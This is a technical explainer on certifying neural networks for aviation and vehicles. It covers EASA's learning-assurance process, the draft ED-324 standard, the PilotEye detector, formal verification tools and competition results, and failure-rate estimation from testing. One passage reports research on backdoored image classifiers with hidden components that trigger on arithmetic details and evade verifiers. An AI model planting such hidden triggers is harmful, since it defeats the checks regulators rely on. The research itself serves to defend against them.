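Developers split the data into three sets for training, tuning (the validation set) and testing. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data point with the other two. Randomly splitting video frames satisfies this rule but still tests the model on near-copies of its training images, because frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points that show almost the same scene. Developers can avoid this by assigning all the frames from a flight to the same set.

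### Complete and representative data

A data set is complete if it contains enough examples from every part of the ODD. It is representative if the examples occur in the same proportions as in service and the developer collected them independently of each other. A thousand images taken on clear days may represent a summer's flying quite well but still be incomplete, because they include no haze.

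One way to test the data for completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each. With four kinds of light, five of weather and five bands of distance, the traffic detector's ODD has 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 cells. Ten thousand images would give an average of 100 per cell, but each additional parameter multiplies the number of cells.

| Parameters in the grid | Cells | Average number of images per cell |
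|---|---|---|
| Light (4), weather (5), distance (5) | 100 | 100 |
| Also background (6) | 600 | 17 |
| Also type of aircraft (5) | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Also direction of view (8) | 24,000 | 0.4 |
| Also image blur (3) | 72,000 | 0.14 |

With all seven parameters, at least 86 per cent of the cells must be empty. Even in the smallest grid, some cells will have fewer images than the average, because conditions are not equally common. If 2 per cent of the images show dusk, 3 per cent show fog and 4 per cent show an aircraft in the farthest band, and the three occur independently, the cell that combines them will contain 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.24 images on average. The developer would need 1.25 million images to expect 30 in that cell. Flying on foggy evenings would be cheaper but would make the data less representative. The developer can resolve this by reporting the results for each cell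 separately and weighting them by how often the conditions occur.

EASA requires the developer's performance tests to cover all pairs of ODD parameters, but not the full grid. The seven parameters have only 548 pairs of values, such as "fog and dusk" or "glider and snow-covered ground", and a single image covers 21 of them, so ten thousand images can easily cover them all. But tests can cover every pair and still miss the hardest case, a glider over snow in haze. Images of a white glider over snow in clear air, the same glider over forest in haze, and an airliner over snow in haze would together cover every pair in that case.

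The braking network has only two inputs, so covering all pairs of input ranges means testing every cell of the grid. If the developer divides closing speed into bands of 10 metres per second and gaps into 0–50, 50–100 and 100–1,000 metres, one cell combines speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second with the longest gaps. The car should never brake in this cell, but it brakes at every speed above 23. Ten tests spread evenly over the cell's speeds would produce about seven false stops. Tests that covered all the code and every neuron had missed this defect.

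Statistical tests can check representativeness for simple parameters. Suppose that 70 per cent of flying takes place in clear air, 20 per cent in haze and 10 per cent in rain, but a test set of 1,000 independent images contains 800, 150 and 50. The chi-square test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

χ² = 100²/700 + 50²/200 + 50²/100 ≈ 51.8

With three categories, chance alone would produce a value above 6 only about one time in twenty, so this set does not match the operating conditions. For a continuous parameter such as altitude, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of images taken below each altitude with the share of flying time spent below it, and uses the largest difference. Both tests require the true proportions, and EASA lists the lack of reliable information about them as one of the main difficulties. Both also assume that the examples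 are independent, but 1,000 frames from one short flight are not independent.

Images pose a further problem because nobody can list every possible background. Principal component analysis reduces each image to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so the images can be plotted. An empty region in the plot may indicate missing data or a combination that cannot occur.

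EASA drew on MLEAP, a research project under the European Union's Horizon Europe programme, for this method and several others. One of the others shows which combinations of features account for most of a data set. Another identifies regions so complex that the set probably contains too few examples of them, and a third measures how similar the training and test sets are. EASA describes the project's three topics as data completeness and representativeness, generalisation to new inputs, and robustness. MLEAP found that developers have to assess completeness case by case with several methods and tools, and that most cases require extensive work and judgement by experts.

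Two competent assessors may disagree about whether the same data set is complete, because there is no agreed numerical threshold for completeness. EASA therefore asks developers to set the criteria for choosing an assessment method in advance. Otherwise, developers could try several methods and report only the one their data passed.

### Training and the first verification

Before training starts, the developer records the type of network, the training algorithm, the error measure that training will minimise, the method for setting the initial weights and the performance expected on each data set. EASA also wants a bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than it did in development. It does not accept models that keep learning in service.

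The developer then trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set. A model that is too simple may miss the real relation between input and output, while one that is too complex may fit noise in the training data. EASA permits a simpler model with a somewhat larger error if it meets the requirements, because it may perform more consistently on new data and is easier to explain. The developer must also show that training is reproducible, because if a second run from different initial weights gives a much worse model, the first result was partly luck.

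Developers should run only the chosen model on the test set. Suppose a model that is slightly too weak has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a developer tested 20 such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. For this reason, EASA warns that a developer who returns to the data or the training settings after a poor test result may need a new, independent test set.

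Besides measuring average performance on that set, the developer adds small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD to see whether the output remains stable. Further tests use snow, fog and other adverse conditions, inputs from outside the ODD, and images deliberately altered to mislead the model.

Many developers adapt a network that another organisation has trained on millions of general images. EASA allows this but requires an assessment of whether the original task and conditions are compatible with the new ones. A developer who buys a finished model can rely on the supplier's documents to meet several training objectives. If the documents are insufficient, the developer has to meet those objectives in another way, which may be impossible without the original data.

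### The deployed model and the independent check

The second V covers moving the trained model to the target computer. EASA asks the developer to specify in advance how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Removing weights to save memory can change the model's behaviour, so the developer must treat it as part of training and verify the result at that stage.

The developer runs the test set again on the deployed model and explains any difference in performance. The developer then tests the model on the target computer, and after that with the real sensors and connections. Testing with the real sensors and connections can reveal faults that testing with stored images does not, such as a camera that delivers frames late.

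The process ends with an independent check of the data and the learning, which EASA calls "verification of verification". Reviewers reconsider the ODD, compare all three data sets with their requirements, and confirm that the test set covers the conditions. This check can start earlier but cannot finish until the deployed model has passed its tests. By then the developer knows where the model fails, and a cluster of failures may reveal a condition missing from the ODD. If most of the aircraft that the model misses are seen against ploughed fields, the ODD probably needs a parameter for ground texture.

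### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE has turned similar ideas into a draft industry standard. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, defines the unit of assurance as the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the traffic detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales each camera image, because a mistake there can make the output wrong even if the network is sound. The constituent may contain several pieces of hardware and software or form part of just one. The existing standards still apply outside it.

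The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which each training example is labelled with the correct answer, and only models that do not change in service. It covers assurance levels only up to C. Durand and colleagues' runway detector would therefore qualify, but a network whose wrong output could cause a catastrophe would not. Human factors and information security are outside its scope, although subgroups have begun work on both. A traffic detector could therefore meet the standard without evidence that pilots notice its warnings in time or that nobody can tamper with its training data, so other rules would have to require that evidence.

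The standard has not yet been published. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The group then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The group plans separate reports on human factors and security for the same date, and reports on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for June 2027.

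### Process evidence and the safety of the product

One objection to relying on a controlled process is that a developer could work carefully through every step of the W and still deliver a dangerous model. Suppose the ODD for the braking network omits the road surface and the reviewers do not notice. The recordings cover all the stated conditions, the labels are right, the test set is independent, and the deployed model matches the trained one. An auditor would find every record in order, but the car would not stop in time on a wet road.

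SAE International and EUROCAE reply that the process is only one of several safeguards. Engineers must still assess the hazards of the whole aircraft function, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment requires a level above C. The ban on learning in service removes another source of risk. The draft also equates safety in machine learning with performance against set thresholds and an accepted error rate, so the developer must measure the product as well as document how it was developed.

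This answers much of the objection, because the test results describe the model itself and a regulator can compare them with the requirement whatever the quality of the development records. But the test set depends on the same list of conditions as the training data, so an omission from the list affects both. Only a better review, trials in real operation or experience in service could reveal the omission.

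The presentation is less convincing where it describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description suits inference code, but not a detector that misses 5 per cent of aircraft. Whether such a detector is acceptable depends on the consequences of a miss and on how precisely the developer has measured the miss rate. The limit at level C is a stronger reply because it restricts the harm from errors that neither the process nor the tests caught. It also implies that the working group does not yet consider this evidence sufficient for the most critical functions.

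### Guidance from EASA and the FAA

EASA's guidance is further advanced but not yet binding. Issue 02 of its concept paper covers models that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA can refer to the paper in an individual certification project, but following it does not guarantee approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act, to support the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act.

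Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and advanced automation (where the human may be remote or absent). EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and called Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The November proposal defers extending the rules to other aviation domains, and EASA's list of its work in September 2026 did not include a second proposal to do so. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for consolidating the guidance and writing rules.

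The FAA was also still developing guidance in July 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Its approach is easier to see in individual projects than in a published set of objectives like EASA's. It researched runway landing with neural networks together with Daedalean, and this work might inform its policy, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean the vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit*. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes models that learn in service from those whose training has ended, which it calls "machine-learned".

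### The traffic detection system

The most prominent test of these ideas is PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean developed with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It uses cameras to look for aircraft, gliders, birds and other hazards that may not transmit their position. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the same evidence in parallel.

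The expected date moved several times. In 2023, Aerospace Testing International reported a target of that year. AIN's *Daedalean Building Blocks Toward AI Powered Autonomy* (2024) gave the end of 2024 or early 2025. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of 2025, at level C, for both PilotEye and a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that by October 2025 the project had passed two of the authorities' four audits and begun the third. In aviation software projects, the first two audits normally examine plans and development, and the third examines verification.

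Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026. Its founder spoke of using the technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones as well as in civil aviation, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026). By October 2026, there was no public report that either authority had certified the detector.

Daedalean's evidence broadly follows the W-shaped process. Its chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company divides the world into regions and collects recordings over different terrain in Europe and the United States. It verifies the trained model on a separate data set and locks it before installation. A product description on SourceHere also lists more than 1,200 hours of flight tests, plus simulation. That is few compared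 with the 100,000 hours that would pass, on average, between major failures at the maximum permitted rate. Neither Scerri's interview nor AOPA's article gives a detection rate, the size of the test set or the results for different weather and distances, which an outside reader would need to judge the detector.

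## Formal verification of a trained network

Flight tests and test sets check a trained model only on recorded inputs. Formal verification proves a property for every input in a stated set, including ones nobody has recorded or thought of. The proof about the braking network took a few lines of algebra. For a network with thousands or millions of weights, engineers use a program called a verifier, which proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

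### Statement of the problem

A trained model is a function f. The engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove the following statement:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For the braking network, X contained every gap up to 20 metres combined with every closing speed from 10 to 30 metres per second, and Y contained every score above zero. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample.

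Robustness is a special case. Let x\* be an image that the model correctly assigns to class c, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel. Then:

- X = {x : |xᵢ − x\*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}
- Y = {outputs in which class c has the highest score}

A proof establishes that no change of this size can alter the classification. Each proof covers changes to one image, so a developer who wants this evidence for 1,000 images needs 1,000 proofs.

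Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, follow standard usage in calling a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound, because it may have missed one. Soundness matters more for certification, because an incomplete verifier wastes the developer's time, but an unsound one can lead an authority to approve a dangerous model.

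### Bounds, splits and solvers

A network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, is small enough to verify by hand:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.2. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network layer by layer. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. h₁ can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ only when x₂ is 1, but the method treats the neurons separately and so includes the impossible case where both equal 1.

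Branch and bound divides a problem into smaller ones and calculates a bound for each. If x₂ is at most 0.5, h₁ can reach 1 but h₂ can only reach 0.5. If x₂ is at least 0.5, the limits are swapped. In both halves y is at most 1.5, so 1.5 is a proven bound for the whole network. Cutting the range of x₂ into n equal slices gives a bound of 1 + 1/n, so five slices prove the requirement.

The true maximum of y is 1, so a stricter requirement that y never exceed 1 would also hold, but slicing could not prove it, however many slices were used. Slicing is also impractical for images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

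Linear bound propagation gives tighter results because it keeps track of the inputs that neurons share. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel, so one calculation without any split gives the same bound as the two halves did.

A verifier can find the exact maximum by splitting the problem into cases based on what each neuron does instead of splitting the inputs. Each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs 0, and once the verifier fixes which of the two every neuron does, the network reduces to a linear formula.

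| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

Solver-based methods search such cases for a counterexample. The engineer gives the solver the network's formulas and the condition y > 1, and the solver reports that no input satisfies them all. Mixed-integer linear programming solvers represent each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search through the cases with arithmetic inside each case.

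A network with n neurons of this type has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A solver can finish only if it rules out most of them early, for example because a bound shows that a neuron always outputs 0. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

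### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is intended to replace the system that airliners carry today. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers modelled how encounters between two aircraft develop, calculated a score for every advisory in every situation, and stored the scores in tables.

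The tables are too large for an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results need hundreds of gigabytes. Even when reduced by a factor of about 180, a horizontal table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the scores. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so at 32 bits per parameter all 45 fit into about 2.3 megabytes.

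The networks only approximate the tables, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. However, the networks are unusually good candidates for proof because their five inputs have a physical meaning: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. An engineer can therefore write down what the output should be. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn.

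In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for networks of this type, and used it to check ten such properties. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear problems. Reluplex lets a neuron's values temporarily break the rule output = max(0, sum), repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Some checks took seconds, others days, and some never finished.

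Several of the ten properties are false for some of the networks, although Christensen and colleagues describe this work as a proof of them. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Verifiers have since settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The properties also leave most encounters unconstrained, so a network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the tables elsewhere. Some designs therefore add a small lookup table that overrides the network where it is wrong.

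### Results of the 2026 competition

An annual competition tracks the progress of these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 24 regular sets of problems. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had counted eight teams and 16 regular sets. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

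| Task | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 62% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |
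| Image classification with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Image classification with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 89% |
| Image classification with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within 116 seconds each, including problems that had once taken days. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that formal proof becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but this is out of date as a general limit because VGGNet-16 is far larger. Durand and colleagues' finding that 2023 verifiers were too slow for real aerospace models also needs rechecking with newer tools.

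Network size is a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also multiply their inputs together, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate than for ReLU alone. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Nobody can confirm those proofs from the competition results, because the proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

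A problem also counts as "solved" when a tool finds a counterexample. All 36 solved traffic-sign problems ended in counterexamples, so no tool proved any sign robust. The percentages for the image classifiers don't describe typical images, because the proposers left out images that a simple method could verify.

Proofs still take a lot of computing time, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. In tests of six such image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. Those unfinished attempts alone took about 35 days of computing.

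Levy and Perl also object that a verifier needs the network's weights, which makers of commercial models often keep secret. This is a serious obstacle for an outside evaluator, but it matters less in aviation, where the applicant has the weights and can run the proofs before showing them to the authority.

### Proofs that include the vehicle's motion

A proof about single outputs does not establish that the vehicle stays safe. The braking network meets its requirement, but a car travelling at 30 m/s that first detects a stopped lorry 20 metres ahead will still hit the lorry. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres to stop.

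The network also fails at low speed. When the closing speed is 2 metres per second or less, 3v − d cannot exceed 6, so the score is never above zero and the car does not brake. Even a car that brakes early therefore releases its brakes once the closing speed drops to 2 metres per second, and rolls into the vehicle ahead unless something else stops it.

A closed-loop proof would expose both problems because it combines the network with the equations of motion. One common method, reachability analysis, has four steps:

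1. The engineer chooses a set of starting positions and speeds.
2. The verifier calculates which outputs the network can produce for that set. If the car would brake from some positions but not from others, the analysis follows both possibilities.
3. The equations of motion give a new set that contains every position and speed the vehicle could reach before the next decision.
4. The verifier checks that the new set contains no collision, and then repeats the process from step 2.

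Each round slightly overestimates the set, and the excess accumulates. After many rounds the set may include collisions that could never happen, and the engineer then has to start again with smaller sets. Christensen and colleagues report that earlier work used reachability to prove that HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on ACAS X, avoid collisions. In HCAS, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, so a proof about it does not cover an intruder that accelerates. A later comparison of methods for this problem found none that was both complete and able to handle large cases.

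An invariant is a set of safe states, each of which leads to a state in the same set, so a vehicle that starts inside can never leave. An invariant therefore covers unlimited time, while reachability covers a limited number of steps. The verifier only has to check one step from every state in the set. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 problems of this kind, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The problems came from nine control tasks with two to six variables.

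Another set of problems concerned the stability of a small drone. To prove stability, the verifier must show that a Lyapunov function, a measure of the drone's distance from its target state, falls at every step. Two tools solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. However, the system had only 275 parameters and used a small neural network to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation holds.

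### Certification credit under DO-333

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers of conventional aircraft software earn certification credit for formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. For the conventional emergency brake, a developer could prove that the program commands braking for every gap below 3*v*, instead of testing chosen gaps and speeds.

The developer has to write the requirement in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, use a sound method, and justify every assumption. A proof does not involve running the code, so it produces no structural coverage. The developer instead shows that the requirements are complete, that each output depends only on the inputs it should, and that the program contains no unnecessary code. Some tests on the target computer are still necessary, because a proof about a program cannot show that the processor works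 as its manual describes.

| Condition for credit | Conventional program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Precise requirement | Usually possible | Possible for ACAS Xu, but not for recognising a runway |
| Sound method | Established methods exist | Exists for the network as a formula with exact numbers |
| Proof that applies to the executable program | Analysis of the machine code, or evidence that the compiler preserves the property | Must also cover quantisation, rounding and the order of additions |
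| Trustworthy tool | Tool qualification | Tool qualification, or an independent check of each proof |
| Complete set of properties | Follows from complete requirements | Missing for almost every network |

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. A few proven properties cannot replace tracing and coverage as evidence against unintended behaviour. Nor does it help to check which inputs affect each output, because in a fully connected network every input can affect every output. Developers can more realistically get certification credit for using proofs in place of individual tests. If a developer has proved that a network meets one requirement throughout its operational design domain, further tests of that requirement on the trained model add no evidence.

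The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed a good candidate to the competition, a set of networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a mechanical component will last. EASA and Collins had examined formal methods for learning assurance in a joint report in 2023. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay stable when up to 16 readings change by between 5 and 40 per cent. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, so that a more worn part does not get a longer estimated life. A third requires the output to stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in certain ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A maintenance engineer could judge whether the estimate in each counterexample is dangerous, which is rarely possible when the counterexample is a list of pixel values.

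### Requirements for camera images

Nobody has a formula for which pixel values make up a pedestrian or a runway. Robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, but it only covers images almost identical to that one. For one of the classifiers trained for easy verification, Ladner and colleagues report 84 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, α,β-CROWN could prove the correct classification for 66 per cent. A similar network trained for changes of up to eight steps was 57 per cent accurate on ordinary images, and the correct classification could be proved for 35 per cent. Training for larger changes therefore greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and eight steps are still far less than the difference between sunshine and shade.

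Proofs about camera movement are just as narrow. One set of competition problems allows a camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by about 0.00025 degrees, but a camera on an aircraft wing will vibrate much more than that. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 problems in this set.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recommend starting with the requirement for the whole system. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object, which can be specified without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Engineers can then work out what the detector has to achieve. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the emergency brake needs 25 metres to stop the car, plus 10 metres if detection takes half a second, so the detector must respond to any obstacle before the gap shrinks to 35 metres. They also recommend building models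 of the environment from data and including their uncertainty, replacing learned components with simpler abstractions in proofs, using formal methods to generate training and test data, and designing for safety from the outset with checks during operation.

The requirement of 35 metres is precise, but a proof still has to connect distances to images. Researchers do this by training a second network, called a generator, to stand in for the camera. It produces an image from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position on the taxiway, its heading, and two values that vary the surroundings. They then join the generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, so the verifier can cover all positions and headings within a stated range. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems about such a taxiing system. In 59 of them,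 the tools proved that the steering command stays close to that of a simple linear model, which engineers can use in a closed-loop analysis.

Results were much worse for a similar road scene, in which a generator produces images of a vehicle at a chosen distance and another network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved only eight of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12, where the estimate fell outside the permitted range.

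The proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. If its training images all came from dry taxiways, it will probably never produce a puddle, and the proof will not apply to wet taxiways. The developer must therefore show with real recordings that the generator represents the operating conditions, which brings back the problem of complete and representative data. The proof is still useful because it removes doubt about how the steering network responds to the generated images, so the remaining testing can focus on how real images differ from them.

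### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complex programs and can contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, a new tool, had 955 such cases, which its developer attributed partly to a late programming error in how it processed counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and even α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only false proofs could lead an authority to approve an unsafe model.

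Giving no incorrect answers does not establish that a verifier is sound either. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as true without an error, but it had proved none of them. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second overall and had no incorrect answers, but a certification authority would still need evidence about the tool itself.

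Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a proof is harder to check. The verifier can record every step in a proof certificate, which a separate program then checks. This makes it much less important who or what wrote the verifier's code. The checker is far simpler than the verifier, so engineers can verify the checker itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first such checker for neural networks that has itself been proved correct.

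For the two-neuron network above, a certificate would list the four cases and a short calculation for each. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a certificate's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove unnecessary proof steps. The best version made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. The smaller proofs need less storage, but their size can still grow exponentially.

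Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and most of those that do use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes certificates in a standard format for an independent checker, and reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually. Until then, an applicant could run two verifiers that use different methods and compare their answers, although both may make the same mistaken assumption about the computer.

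### The proved model and the executed program

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but the result of running the program also depends on the number format and the order of additions. Several works, including *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call for proofs about the implementation instead. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the differences between the formula and the implementation are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from existing verifiers.

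Szász and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit the difference. They built image classifiers with a hidden component that reacts to the number format or to the order of additions. The classifiers recognised 98 per cent of test images in most environments, but only 0.1 per cent in an environment that triggered the component. Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All missed the component that reacted to the number format and the best-hidden of those that reacted to the order of additions.

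An attacker who knew a good deal about the target computer built these networks, so they provide little evidence of how often rounding causes problems in an honestly trained network. The best-hidden component was not active in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. But to rule out tampering, a company that buys a finished model needs control over where the weights came from as well as a proof.

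The competition has had the same difficulty with ordinary networks. Its earlier rules allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers specified a fixed version of the software that runs the network and required counterexamples to satisfy the original input limits exactly. This makes the decisions reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case may still give a different result on another system.

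One remedy is to leave a margin, as with the braking network's quantised weights. If rounding can change the score by at most 0.01 in any order of additions, a proof that the exact score stays above 0.01 also proves that the score the program computes stays above zero. Rounding error is harder to keep small in a deep network. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places and makes rounding errors easier to bound. Because the ONNX file format leaves out details of the calculation, researchers have also translated networks into C code and verified that code like any other program.

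Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds cover the executed program if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and fixed order of additions as the program. This favours simple processors that carry out operations in a known order. A graphics processor may be faster, but if it changes the order between runs, the developer has to prove the property for every possible order.

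## Failure rates estimated from testing

If nobody can write a requirement as a formula, as with recognising a runway, the developer can test the model on labelled examples, count its mistakes and estimate how often it will fail in use. This doesn't require knowing the model's weights, but it assumes that the examples are representative of what the model will encounter in use and independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next. The labels must also be correct, because if the labeller missed a distant aircraft, a detector that also misses it will be marked correct.

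### Failure-free trials and the bound they support

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of its inputs. It handles one random input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen n successes and no failure can rule out every value of p that would have made this result at most 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the developer needs roughly 3/p trials. For p = 10⁻³ the exact number is 2,995.

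The 5 per cent is roughly the chance that a model that fails once in a thousand inputs would still pass such a test, not the chance that a model that has passed fails that often. If one failure occurs during testing, the same claim can still be made, but it needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The calculation for hours of operation is almost the same. At a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so t must be about 3/λ for that chance to fall to 5%.

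| Assurance level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Even if Daedalean's traffic detector had flown its 1,200 test hours without failure, those hours would only support a claim that its failure rate is at most one per 400 hours.

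### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993, both about conventional software, argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates at the bottom of this table. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so 10,000 copies running at the same time would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

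The two NASA engineers then examined the usual methods for avoiding this problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that testers find and repair. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

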